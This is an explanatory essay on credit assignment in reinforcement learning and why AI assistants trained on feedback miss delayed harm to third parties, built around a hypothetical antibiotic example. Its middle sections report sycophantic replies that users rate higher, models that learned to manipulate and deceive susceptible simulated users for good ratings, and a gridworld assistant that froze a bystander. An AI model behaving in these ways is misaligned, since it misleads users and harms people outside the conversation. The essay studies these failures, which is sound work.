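# Why AI systems learn so little from delayed, diffuse harm to third parties

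## Learning from harm to people outside the conversation

AI assistants learn much of their behaviour from feedback. The developer scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This works well when the score comes soon after the action and is clearly tied to it. But an AI system can also harm people outside its conversations, and such harm is often delayed, spread thinly across many people and mixed with harm from other causes. Computer scientists use the term *credit assignment* for the task of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome, good or bad. They have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly in games and simulations, where the outcome is known.

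Members of the public increasingly ask language models about symptoms and medicines, according to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmarking study of respiratory questions. Suppose a user describes a cough that would have cleared up by itself, and the assistant suggests asking a doctor for antibiotics. The user feels that someone has taken the cough seriously and gives the answer a thumbs-up, which the developer receives the same day.

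The harm from using antimicrobial drugs comes later, and to other people. *why amr*, by the Global Leaders Group on AMR (antimicrobial resistance), explains that microbes become resistant, not patients, so even someone who uses these drugs responsibly can catch a resistant infection. *Antimicrobial resistance explained*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), notes that microbes pass from person to person and between people and animals. WHO estimates that more than 4.7 million deaths in 2021 were associated with bacterial resistance, though not necessarily caused by it, and reports that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 were resistant to antibiotics.

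One assistant's contribution to antibiotic resistance would be tiny and hard to see, because resistance has many causes. *GP or ChatGPT?*, a study of language models as an aid to family doctors, reports that up to 80% of antibiotics are prescribed in general practice and names inappropriate prescribing as a major cause of resistance. *Antimicrobial Resistance*, an entry from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), adds environmental contamination and the misuse of antimicrobials in animal health and plant production. Poor hospital hygiene also contributes.

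The example is hypothetical, and current systems may well behave better. *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* describes a test of six chatbots on written patient cases. They prescribed correctly 88% to 100% of the time, but were less reliable at choosing the drug that national guidelines recommend.

A *principal* is a person or organisation that an AI system acts for. The user with the cough is one, and so is a business that deploys the assistant, such as a pharmacy chain. Usage varies a little, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts itself among Claude's principals, along with the operators who build products on the model and the end users. A *third party* is anyone affected by the system's action who is neither its principal nor its developer, such as a patient who picks up a resistant infection five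 years later in another city.

Three things stand between that patient and any correction of the assistant.

- Delay breaks learning because the training run that shaped the advice is over, and the developer has probably replaced the model, before the infection exists.
- Spread breaks learning because each stranger carries too small a share of the harm to notice it, let alone report it to anyone who could turn the report into a score.
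- Other causes break learning because even a perfect count of resistant infections rises and falls for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant.

Delay, diffuseness and harm to third parties don't always occur together. Asbestos takes decades to cause mesothelioma, but doctors could trace the cancer to it because the disease is very rare and has few other causes. Resistance from needless antibiotic use involves all three obstacles.

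### What the training update contains

The mechanics of training by feedback show where the harm drops out. A *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into an action; here it is the trained model, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which a training run collects reward, and nothing after its end counts. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the total that training tries to raise, the return from step $t$ onward, as

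$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} R(S_k, A_k)$$

where $R(S_k, A_k)$ is the reward for taking action $A_k$ in situation $S_k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The important symbol for present purposes is $T$, the last step of the episode. It is tempting to think of a distant harm as a term that discounting has shrunk. If the infection comes after $T$, there is no term to shrink.

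Training then asks how each action compares with the alternatives. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the average expected in the same situation:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = q^{\pi}(s,a) - v^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on, and $v^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under the policy as it stands. In the common family of methods that adjust the policy directly, the change to the model's parameters is proportional to the average of

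$$A^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The second factor is the direction in which moving the parameters makes action $a$ more likely. A positive advantage therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect in the cough example. The model drafts four replies to the same user. Two suggest antibiotics, and each gets a reward of 0.9. The other two explain that the cough will probably pass, and each gets 0.6. The average is 0.75, so the antibiotic replies have an advantage of +0.15, the others have −0.15, and the update favours antibiotics. Now suppose that each antibiotic reply also does 0.4 of harm to strangers, measured in the same units. With that harm subtracted, the antibiotic replies are worth 0.5 and the others are still worth 0.6. The average is then 0.55 and the advantages are −0.05 and +0.05, so the update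 should have favoured the replies that didn't suggest antibiotics. It favoured antibiotics even though the training run worked as designed, because the reward didn't include the harm to strangers.

Feeding the national resistance rate into the reward would not help either. Training would subtract the same number from the rewards of all four replies, and therefore from their average, leaving the advantages unchanged. Only a difference in harm between replies can change what the model learns. A signal that penalized every antibiotic reply equally would also be wrong, because the same cough can come from pneumonia, and some users need the drug. A useful signal would therefore measure how much more harm a reply to a particular kind of user did than another reply would have done.

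Rewards for language models come mainly from two places. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those judgements. Its predictions are then used as rewards in training. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) traces this approach to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The later alternative is an *outcome reward*, a score for how things turned out. A program can often compute this score, for example by checking whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether software passes its tests.

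Human raters and automatic checks miss different harms. A rater sees the reply and can mark it down for a harm the rater already knows about, though the evidence is mixed on how closely ratings track consequences. An automatic check tests a result instead of an impression, but only a result that a program can verify before the episode ends. A checker for the cough assistant might confirm that the user booked an appointment, but it could not confirm that a stranger stayed well in 2031.

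### Credit assignment, old and new

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) contains the classic statement of the problem. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" If a task takes a million decisions, each could get a millionth of the credit. Minsky observed that this works only when the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, and that systems with such independent decisions are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

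Minsky's cautionary example was a learning program by a researcher named Friedberg. It generated random 64-instruction programs, ran them, and after each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this partly to the problem of credit assignment. A program works because groups of instructions work together, so little is learned by reinforcing single instructions. He also agreed with Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" holds enough information for a machine to learn from in any reasonable time. Newell proposed breaking the task into subgoals and rewarding those.

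Both men assumed that the result of the game was known. The cough assistant has no such result to learn from, only many infections, some of which would have happened anyway.

In the modern definition, given by Pignatelli and colleagues, credit assignment is the problem of learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. An action can be optimal without influencing the outcome. In their simplest illustration, an agent's opening choice settles the outcome, so its later actions can all be optimal and still deserve no special credit. Similarly, if a user had already decided to demand antibiotics, the assistant's encouragement changed nothing. Learning from finite experience is the harder condition to meet, because weaker influence takes more cases to detect.

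Language models have made the old problem bigger. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) on a set of competition maths problems, and that common training methods give every token the same advantage. The problem is worse for systems that act over many turns, browsing or calling software tools, where a wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose methods that change how credit is assigned to actions. In the standard set-up it describes, the reward comes at the end of the task, based on an outcome such as success or failure, and the methods divide it among the actions that led to it. These methods are useful, but in the antibiotic example nobody has recorded the outcome for the strangers,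 so no reward reflects it.

"Who or what deserves the credit?" runs together three questions which need different evidence.

It can be hard to tell which moment mattered. The user may have talked to the assistant six times that winter, and one reply in the third conversation may have tipped the decision. Pignatelli and colleagues survey this temporal problem, and algorithms can assign a late reward to an early action once someone has the reward.

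Harm is hard to trace to one agent when several may have contributed. The assistant suggested antibiotics, but a doctor signed the prescription, a pharmacist filled it, and a farmer upstream was giving antibiotics to healthy pigs. Pignatelli and colleagues leave this problem out of their survey, and only 4 of Zhang's 56 core methods address settings with several agents.

A hard winter leads more people to consult the assistant and puts more people in hospital, so cough questions and resistant infections could rise together whatever the assistant advised. Knowing when everything happened and who was involved would not show whether the advice contributed. Zhang proves that when a hidden condition drives the choice of action, a record of text, action and reward may not be enough to determine even whether the action helped or hurt. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, measures of causal influence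 remain reliable when circumstances change but are very hard to learn, while the values that most systems learn are closer to statistical correlation, which is easier to learn but less reliable when circumstances change.

### What a loyal agent leaves to others

This matters most for systems designed to be loyal. Under the common law of agency, a human agent has a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines how far that duty could extend to AI. A user would not want an assistant that quietly served an advertiser, and Kolt thinks such a duty would protect users who cannot write instructions for every contingency.

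Kolt also argues that building AI agents to reliably pursue one person's goals is too narrow an aim, because it ignores the "negative externalities" that fall on third parties. The article's example is an agent that runs an online shop and buys stock with a terrible environmental record. Agency law has an older version of this concern, that delegation lets a principal's enterprise grow and a bigger enterprise puts the public at greater risk. AI increases the scale much further because a developer can copy one trained system as often as it likes. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics too readily affects one practice, but a model that recommends them too readily does so in every conversation about a cough. A single correction to the model would also reach all of those conversations.

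A system told to favour its principal therefore relies on some other process to detect the harm this does to outsiders. That can be a sensible division of labour, and the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of assigned responsibility offers one defence of it, but the other process has to exist. An instruction to consider third parties does not replace that process, because it does not show how large the harm is or which replies cause it.

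Microbiologists and epidemiologists established the link between antibiotic use and resistance long ago, and their published work is part of the text from which language models learn. That may be part of why chatbots do well on written antibiotic cases. An assistant can give careful advice about antibiotics without receiving any signal from the strangers harmed by resistance, so the example makes the technology look better at learning from such harm than it is. Learning would be harder if assistants began to cause a harm that nobody had yet studied. The model would have no literature to learn from, raters would not know to object, and the user would still be pleased the same day.

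## Whose reactions reach training

Current language models are trained on feedback from several sources. Paid annotators compare draft replies, users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, other models grade replies against written principles, and programs check whether a task succeeded. The patient who catches a resistant infection five years later gives none of this feedback. It might still reflect that patient's interests, but some sources could do this better than others.

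### Paid annotators

Annotators mostly do their work before a model is released. A contractor ranks two or more replies to the same prompt and sees only their text, not their effects.

Whether an annotator can speak for strangers depends on the annotator's role, which developers rarely specify. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, annotators know something the designers don't, about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, annotators have a right to decide, whether or not they are correct, because they represent the wider population.

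Coyne's clearest case of extension is InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for hiring. Annotators hired this way pass on about as much concern for strangers as the researchers already have. An annotator who knew a lot about antibiotic resistance and marked down replies the researchers thought harmless would have looked like a bad annotator.

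Using annotators as a source of evidence leaves more room to account for harm to third parties. In work that Anthropic published in 2022, crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the researchers did not filter them by agreement. For questions of fact, Coyne would choose annotators for their expertise. An infectious-disease doctor could probably say which of two replies about a cough would lead to more needless prescriptions. Coyne also argues for recruiting a varied pool, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position often foresee harms to themselves that outsiders miss. A varied pool helps when the people at risk know who they are. A wheelchair user can spot what is wrong with advice on refitting a shop entrance, but the people who will catch resistant infections in 2031 do not form a recognisable group today.

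A panel has authority only if it is a random or representative sample, a sort of "mini-legislature" in Coyne's phrase. Such a panel could legitimately decide how much a user's comfort should weigh against a small risk to everyone else. Many of the people exposed to that risk would belong to the population the panel represents, although people in other countries and children not yet born might not. But somebody would still have to tell the panel how many infections a reply causes.

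Coyne argues that a developer cannot combine extension with authority, because annotators' authority depends on their independence, and screening them for agreement with the designers destroys that independence. A company that tried to combine the two could claim that the public had approved its model's behaviour while making most of the decisions itself. Coyne calls this risk "responsibility laundering".

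### User ratings

Users rate replies after a model's release, often within seconds of reading them. They know their own situation far better than any contractor does. But they also have a stake in the outcome, which can bias their ratings when the reply concerns somebody else.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied conflicts between users and an absent person. In one experiment, 804 people each imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified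 or unjustified.

Afterwards the participants said how far they thought they should apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. Their willingness to repair the conflict was 28% lower with the flattering reply in the imagined disputes, and 10% lower in the live conversations. Yet in both experiments they rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. The flattering replies were also significantly less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view (p < 0.001). Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why participants were less willing to make amends.

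Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in *Science* in March, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that a single exchange with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility.

The experiments measured users' intentions and collected no reports from the other people in the quarrels, so they don't show that a friend or a flatmate went without an apology. The comparison may also enlarge the effect, because the alternative in the live experiment was a model instructed to find the user's conduct "morally unacceptable". A neutral adviser would perhaps have produced a result somewhere between the two. The ratings bear more directly on training, because developers collect this kind of data. Training on them would favour the reply that left the other person out. Users would be poorly placed to notice, since participants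 described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

Optimising hard for user reactions can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving acceptably with the rest, so average behaviour across all users could look acceptable. Filtering the training data with AI judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The result is more worrying for outsiders because the victims in these simulations were the users themselves, which shows that ratings can miss harm even to the people who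 give them.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Tests on a small share of users had looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

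The correction took only days because the users who received the flattery could see it and complained in public. Strangers harmed by a reply they never read would not know to complain about it. Flattery was not unique to that update. The GPT-4o version that Cheng and colleagues tested for it dated from November 2024, months before the update.

### AI judges and automatic checks

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use language models to judge replies. In *constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a model decides which of two replies fits them better. These judgments are available almost immediately during training, for as many replies as the developer can afford to grade.

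Coyne reads this as a mixture of roles. The designers extend their own preferences when they choose the principles. The judging model then interprets those principles using what it learned from a vast body of human writing, which serves as a kind of evidence about what people mean by "harmful". In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group picks the principles instead. That group might be chosen because it is representative.

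Written principles are the best way so far to get third parties considered in training. A developer can add a principle about considering people outside the conversation, and the judge model can apply it to every reply, including those a tired contractor would have approved. Its grades may also reflect the medical literature better than most contractors' would. But the judge model grades the same text a contractor would have read, so its grades don't take into account what happened to anyone afterwards.

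With an automatic check, a stranger can affect the score only if a programmer thought of the stranger and wrote a test. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Every booking succeeds, but the manager's colleagues find it harder and harder to meet.

Yang and colleagues built a small simulation of this situation, in which a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. The assistant moves boxes and learns from a computed score that depends only on the user. Under one objective, the score measures how much control the user has over the future. Under the other, the assistant infers the user's goal and works towards it.

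The measure of harm is *empowerment*, roughly how much difference an agent's own actions make to what happens next. For the bystander in situation $s$, it is

$$E_B(s) = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

where $A_{0:H-1}$ is the bystander's next $H$ moves, $S_H$ is the state of the grid after them, and $I$ is the mutual information between the two, the amount that knowing the moves reveals about the resulting state. The experiments set $H$ to 3. If the bystander ends up in the same place whatever it does, the value is zero. Yang and colleagues add this up over an episode and compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random. They count the bystander as disempowered if its total is lower with the trained assistant.

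They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment was as follows.

| What the assistant can do | Trained for the user's control | Trained for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

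The bottom row shows how much the objective matters. Whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, an assistant working towards the user's inferred goal froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise around the goal. Under the other objective, the calculation of the user's control already included a bystander moving at random, so the assistant had less reason to freeze anyone.

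The percentages need some care because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner. A random assistant will sometimes free it by accident, while the trained assistant leaves the box in place because the user never needs that corner. This counts as disempowerment, though many people would call it a failure to help. The setting is also a five-by-five grid, which is much simpler than an office.

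Even so, the simulation, unlike the antibiotic example, separates the effect of leaving someone out of the reward from the effects of delay and spread. The harm is immediate, falls on one identifiable bystander, and is easy for the simulator to compute, but the assistant learned nothing from it because the bystander's losses were not part of its score. Delay and spread make such harm harder to measure, but leaving someone out of the reward is enough to keep their losses from affecting training. When Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the score, the bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered it, and saw no significant change in the others. The user earned significantly less reward.

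### Two people, one of them asked

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, supply a way to calculate who gains and who loses when a developer pools everyone's feedback. They describe each choice between two replies by the difference between the replies' features, a list of numbers $\alpha_z$. The features might be how reassuring a reply is and how much antibiotic use it leads to. A second list, $\theta_n$, records how much person $n$ cares about each feature. A model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first reply with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The model's *impact vector* is then

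$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

averaged over the choices that the model meets in use. Subtracting one half sets the impact of a coin-tossing model to zero. Each person's welfare is the inner product of that person's preferences with the impact vector:

$$U_n = \theta_n^\top \psi$$

An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the products. People with different preferences can therefore get very different welfare from the same model.

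Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF on pooled, anonymous labels has the same impact as a simple lottery: for each question, draw a labeller at random and give the answer that this labeller would choose. The proof assumes that people's preferences are linear in the features and that training and use involve the same mix of questions. If $\psi^*$ is the impact that would maximise average welfare, and $\bar\theta$ is the average of everyone's preferences, then pooling loses

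$$\bar\theta^\top(\psi^* - \psi^{\text{RLHF}})$$

In their set-up, the people who label are also the people affected. It covers the stranger's case if one of those people has no chance of being drawn to label. Suppose the AI only has to decide whether to suggest antibiotics for a cough. Compared with advice to wait, the suggestion brings one more unit of reassurance and one more unit of antibiotic resistance, so $\alpha = (1, 1)$. The user values reassurance at 0.3 and gives no weight to resistance, so $\theta_{\text{user}} = (0.3, 0)$. The stranger loses 0.4 from resistance and gets nothing from the reassurance, so $\theta_{\text{stranger}} = (0, -0.4)$.

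Only the user provides labels, and the user always prefers antibiotics. The model learns to suggest them every time, so its impact is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The user's welfare is 0.15 and the stranger's is −0.20, an average of −0.025. A model that always advised waiting would have the opposite impact and an average welfare of +0.025, so asking only the user lowers average welfare by 0.05.

Asking both people which reply they prefer recovers only half of the lost welfare. They disagree every time, so the model learns to choose between the replies at random, and the two people's combined welfare is zero. The stranger has more at stake, but when both people have firm preferences, each label records only which reply someone prefers, not how strongly they prefer it.

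A developer also cannot fix the problem by weighting some labellers more heavily. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that even if the developer chooses a different mix of labellers for every question, the model's score on each question stays between the lowest and highest scores in the pool. If everyone in the pool prefers the antibiotic reply, every reweighted model will also rank it higher.

They propose a floor under each person's welfare. With a floor of zero for the stranger, the model in the example could no longer favour antibiotics. They tested such floors on 2,387 annotators' preferences among language-model replies. Ordinary pooling left some annotators worse off than random choice would have, even though all of them had been asked for their preferences. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare. But to set a floor for someone, a developer must know what that person cares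 about and how the model's replies affect it, and nobody has found this out for the stranger.

### Concern for outsiders

Training takes some account of people outside the conversation. Many annotators dislike replies that would help a user hurt someone, and developers ask them to look for harm. Coyne cites a rule against threatening statements that DeepMind gave its annotators in 2022. Many users also care about other people. In the two-person example, the user might dislike resistance more than they value the reassurance, and would then label for the stranger's benefit without being asked.

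A labeller's concern for strangers changes the label only if it outweighs the labeller's reasons for choosing the other answer. Someone who gives reassurance a weight of 0.3 and antibiotic resistance a weight of 0.2 still picks antibiotics, which is the same label that someone with no concern about resistance would give. Mild concern for strangers can therefore be absent from the data even if every labeller shares it.

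Annotators and principles work best for harm that a reader can recognise in the text, such as a threat, a plan to defraud a neighbour or a lie about a named person. Careless advice about antibiotics also qualifies if the reader or the judging model can recognise the medical error. Recognisable harm still gets through. Cheng and colleagues gave models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had found the poster at fault, and on average the models' replies cleared the poster in 51% of cases. In one case from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o's reply called the intention commendable and blamed the park. The other visitors were easy to think of, and the most popular human answer said to take the rubbish home. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and newer models may do better.

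Other harms can't be detected from the reply. Suppose an assistant sends every driver in a city down the same quiet street because it is two minutes faster. Each answer is correct and each driver is pleased, but the street's residents get the traffic. A rater comparing two routes for one driver has no reason to mark down the faster one. Hindsight simulation, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge, is meant to reveal some of these harms. Incident reports can also reach a developer much later, if someone connects the harm with the assistant.

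## Carrying a late outcome back to an early action

Suppose someone does connect the resistant infection with the assistant, and the developer receives that outcome as a number attached to the right conversation. The developer would still have to work out how much one reply contributed, with five years of other events in between. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, has several methods for estimating this.

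The oldest way to handle delay is the discount factor. The return, as defined earlier, multiplies a reward that comes $n$ steps later by $\gamma^n$. With a factor of 0.99, a harm keeps 37% of its weight if it comes 100 steps later, and about 0.004% if it comes 1,000 steps later. If each step were a day, a harm five years away would count for about a hundred-millionth as much as the same harm today.

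The discount factor can be set higher than 0.99. At 0.999, the penalty 1,000 steps later keeps 37% of its weight, and at 1 it keeps all of it. But as Pignatelli and colleagues explain, a factor below 1 ensures that each exact update brings a policy's estimated values closer to the true ones. It also gives less weight to distant rewards, which tend to be the noisiest.

### Waiting for the result, or predicting it

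The most direct way to value an action is to wait until the episode ends and add up the rewards. This approach, called the Monte Carlo method, is unbiased, so the average total approaches the action's true value over enough episodes. But each total also includes the effects of everything else that happened between the action and the end of the episode.

Suppose one action is better than another by 1 unit, and every later step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With one later step, it would take about 8 trials of each action for the difference to be twice its standard error. With 100 later steps it would take about 800, and with 1,000 about 8,000.

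Temporal-difference learning avoids much of this noise by updating each state's value from the value of the next state. After each step, the system computes an error,

$$\delta_t = R(S_t, A_t) + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t)$$

and moves its estimate $v(S_t)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards closing it. The error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus what the system had expected. A chess program can learn in this way that a move was bad as soon as it leads to a position the program already rates as poor, without playing on to the loss.

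Information about a new outcome moves back slowly, though. Suppose an episode has five steps and a penalty of 1 at the end, every estimate starts at zero, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The first run changes only the estimate for the last step. The second run changes the one before it, and the full penalty reaches the first step on the fifth run. A chain of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 runs, and more with a smaller $\alpha$. A system that stores its experience can save time by replaying old runs instead of collecting new ones, but it still needs at least one run that reached the end.

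Updating one estimate from another also introduces bias, because an error in the later estimate passes to the earlier one. For the cough assistant, the useful intermediate state would be a needless prescription. If the system could observe the prescription and already had a realistic estimate of its harm to strangers, it could lower its estimate of the reply's value within days. But temporal-difference learning would pass back an estimate that omitted this harm just as quickly.

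*Eligibility traces* speed up the journey. The system keeps a number $e_t(s)$ for each state, which jumps when it visits the state and then fades by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every step, with $\lambda$ set by the designer between 0 and 1. Each new error then updates all recently visited states at once, in proportion to their traces:

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \alpha\, \delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

Eligibility traces need only the rewards and a record of visits. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, a trace falls to about 10% of its initial value after 20 steps and 0.001% after 100.

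Traces also give more credit to more recent actions, which can be badly wrong. Pignatelli and colleagues use the example of an agent that picks up a key, wanders for hundreds of steps and then opens a door to a reward. The last few steps of wandering get more credit than picking up the key. In cases like this, the early action leads to a reward only if the agent later does something else right. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish them from *delayed reinforcement*, where the later decisions hardly affect the outcome and the system has to ignore them. The antibiotic example is mostly delayed reinforcement, but a recency rule would put most of the blame for an infection in 2031 on what the assistant said that year.

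### Redistributing the result

Some methods drop the assumption that recent actions matter most. RUDDER, which dates from 2019, trains a network on completed episodes to predict the final return from the record so far. The credit for a step is the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = \hat{R}(s_{0:t}) - \hat{R}(s_{0:t-1})$$

Here $s_{0:t}$ is everything up to step $t$. If the predicted return is −0.10 before the assistant suggests antibiotics and −0.14 afterwards, the suggestion is assigned the difference, −0.04. The system then treats these amounts as immediate rewards, so the original delay no longer affects the learning rule.

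RUDDER needs many finished episodes with known returns, including enough bad ones for the network to learn what precedes them. The network's prediction can also change because a step reveals information. If the user mentions living in a care home, the predicted harm may rise even though mentioning it harmed nobody. Pignatelli and colleagues find that redistribution methods consistently beat their temporal-difference baselines in experiments on delayed rewards, but that nobody has yet justified the improvement theoretically.

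*Hindsight credit assignment*, also from 2019, works backwards from the outcome. It compares how often the policy takes an action in a given situation with how often it turns out to have taken that action among episodes that ended with return $z$:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a,z) = \left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s, z)}\right) z$$

Suppose the assistant suggests antibiotics for half of all coughs, but for 60% of the coughs that ended in harm, where $z = -1$. Each antibiotic suggestion in a harmful episode gets $(1 - 0.5/0.6)(-1)$, or about −0.17. Advice to wait made up 40% of the harmful cases, so it gets +0.25. If antibiotics were suggested in 50% of the harmful cases, both would get zero.

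The formula doesn't include elapsed time, so a five-year delay would be no worse than a five-second one. But somebody still has to match the harm to the conversation, and there must be enough harmful cases to estimate the 60%. The assistant also has to vary its advice. If it always suggested antibiotics, both probabilities would be 1 and the credit would be zero, however many people fell ill.

### One score for the whole attempt

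Much of the current work on language models uses a cruder method. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), introduced in 2024, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the final scores. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Many versions then divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Before any division, every token of a successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.75, and every token of a failed one gets −0.25. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The earlier example of four replies about a cough used the same scheme.

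This formula has no discount factor, so a penalty at the end of a 20,000-token attempt counts as much for the first token as for the last. Some newer methods for agents do discount the returns of individual steps, but over short episodes, such as household tasks limited to 50 steps.

The resistant infection gets no weight in either case, because it comes after the episode. In the standard mathematics, an episode ends when the system enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and where every reward is zero. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 gives full weight to harm at step 1,000 of a longer episode, but harm that occurs the day after the episode ends still gets none.

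Developers choose where an episode ends. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out, and a *session* as a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. One episode can span several sessions if the system keeps its state between them. A developer could therefore define the cough task as lasting until the user recovers, so that the episode includes side effects and return visits. But to include resistance in strangers, the episode would have to last for years and cover people who never opened the app. The system could not be updated on the outcome until the episode ended, and the return would include the noise of all those years.

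Developers already find much shorter episodes difficult. Zhang's survey describes a move from single answers to agents that typically take 10 to 100 or more turns. Each turn includes a call to the model and a response from an outside system.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problem | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths problem | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household task or online purchase | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
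| Repairing a fault in real software | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

GRPO uses one number for all of those turns. Zhang reports that, as one consequence, agents trained on sparse final scores settled into repeating safe actions. The researchers who observed this called it the "echo trap."

Individual steps are also hard to judge. In mathematics a program can often check an intermediate line, but nobody can tell whether a web search was a good idea until the results come back. Even then, a step that looks bad may have been the best choice given what the agent knew, or a sensible attempt to find out more. Zhang notes that most current methods do not distinguish these cases from mistakes.

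### Finer credit within the episode

One remedy is to compare individual steps. A method called GiGPO finds points where several attempts reached the same observed state, such as the same page of an online shop, and compares how well the attempts went from there. An attempt that chose the right product but later made mistakes at checkout can still get credit for the choice.

Step comparisons seem to work best alongside the final score. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested different mixtures of the two on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The final score alone led to 85.9% success, step comparisons alone to 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture to 93.1%. Giving step comparisons more weight where the model's own response had been more surprising raised success to 96.9%. Shuffling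 those weights among the steps of each attempt cut it to 88.5%, so the gain depended on which steps got the weight. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the differences are more informative than the levels.

Comparisons between papers need more caution. Published ALFWorld results for GiGPO with the same size of model range from 86.7% to 93.3%, depending on the version of the training software and how much history the agent sees. That spread is as large as many of the reported improvements of newer methods over GiGPO.

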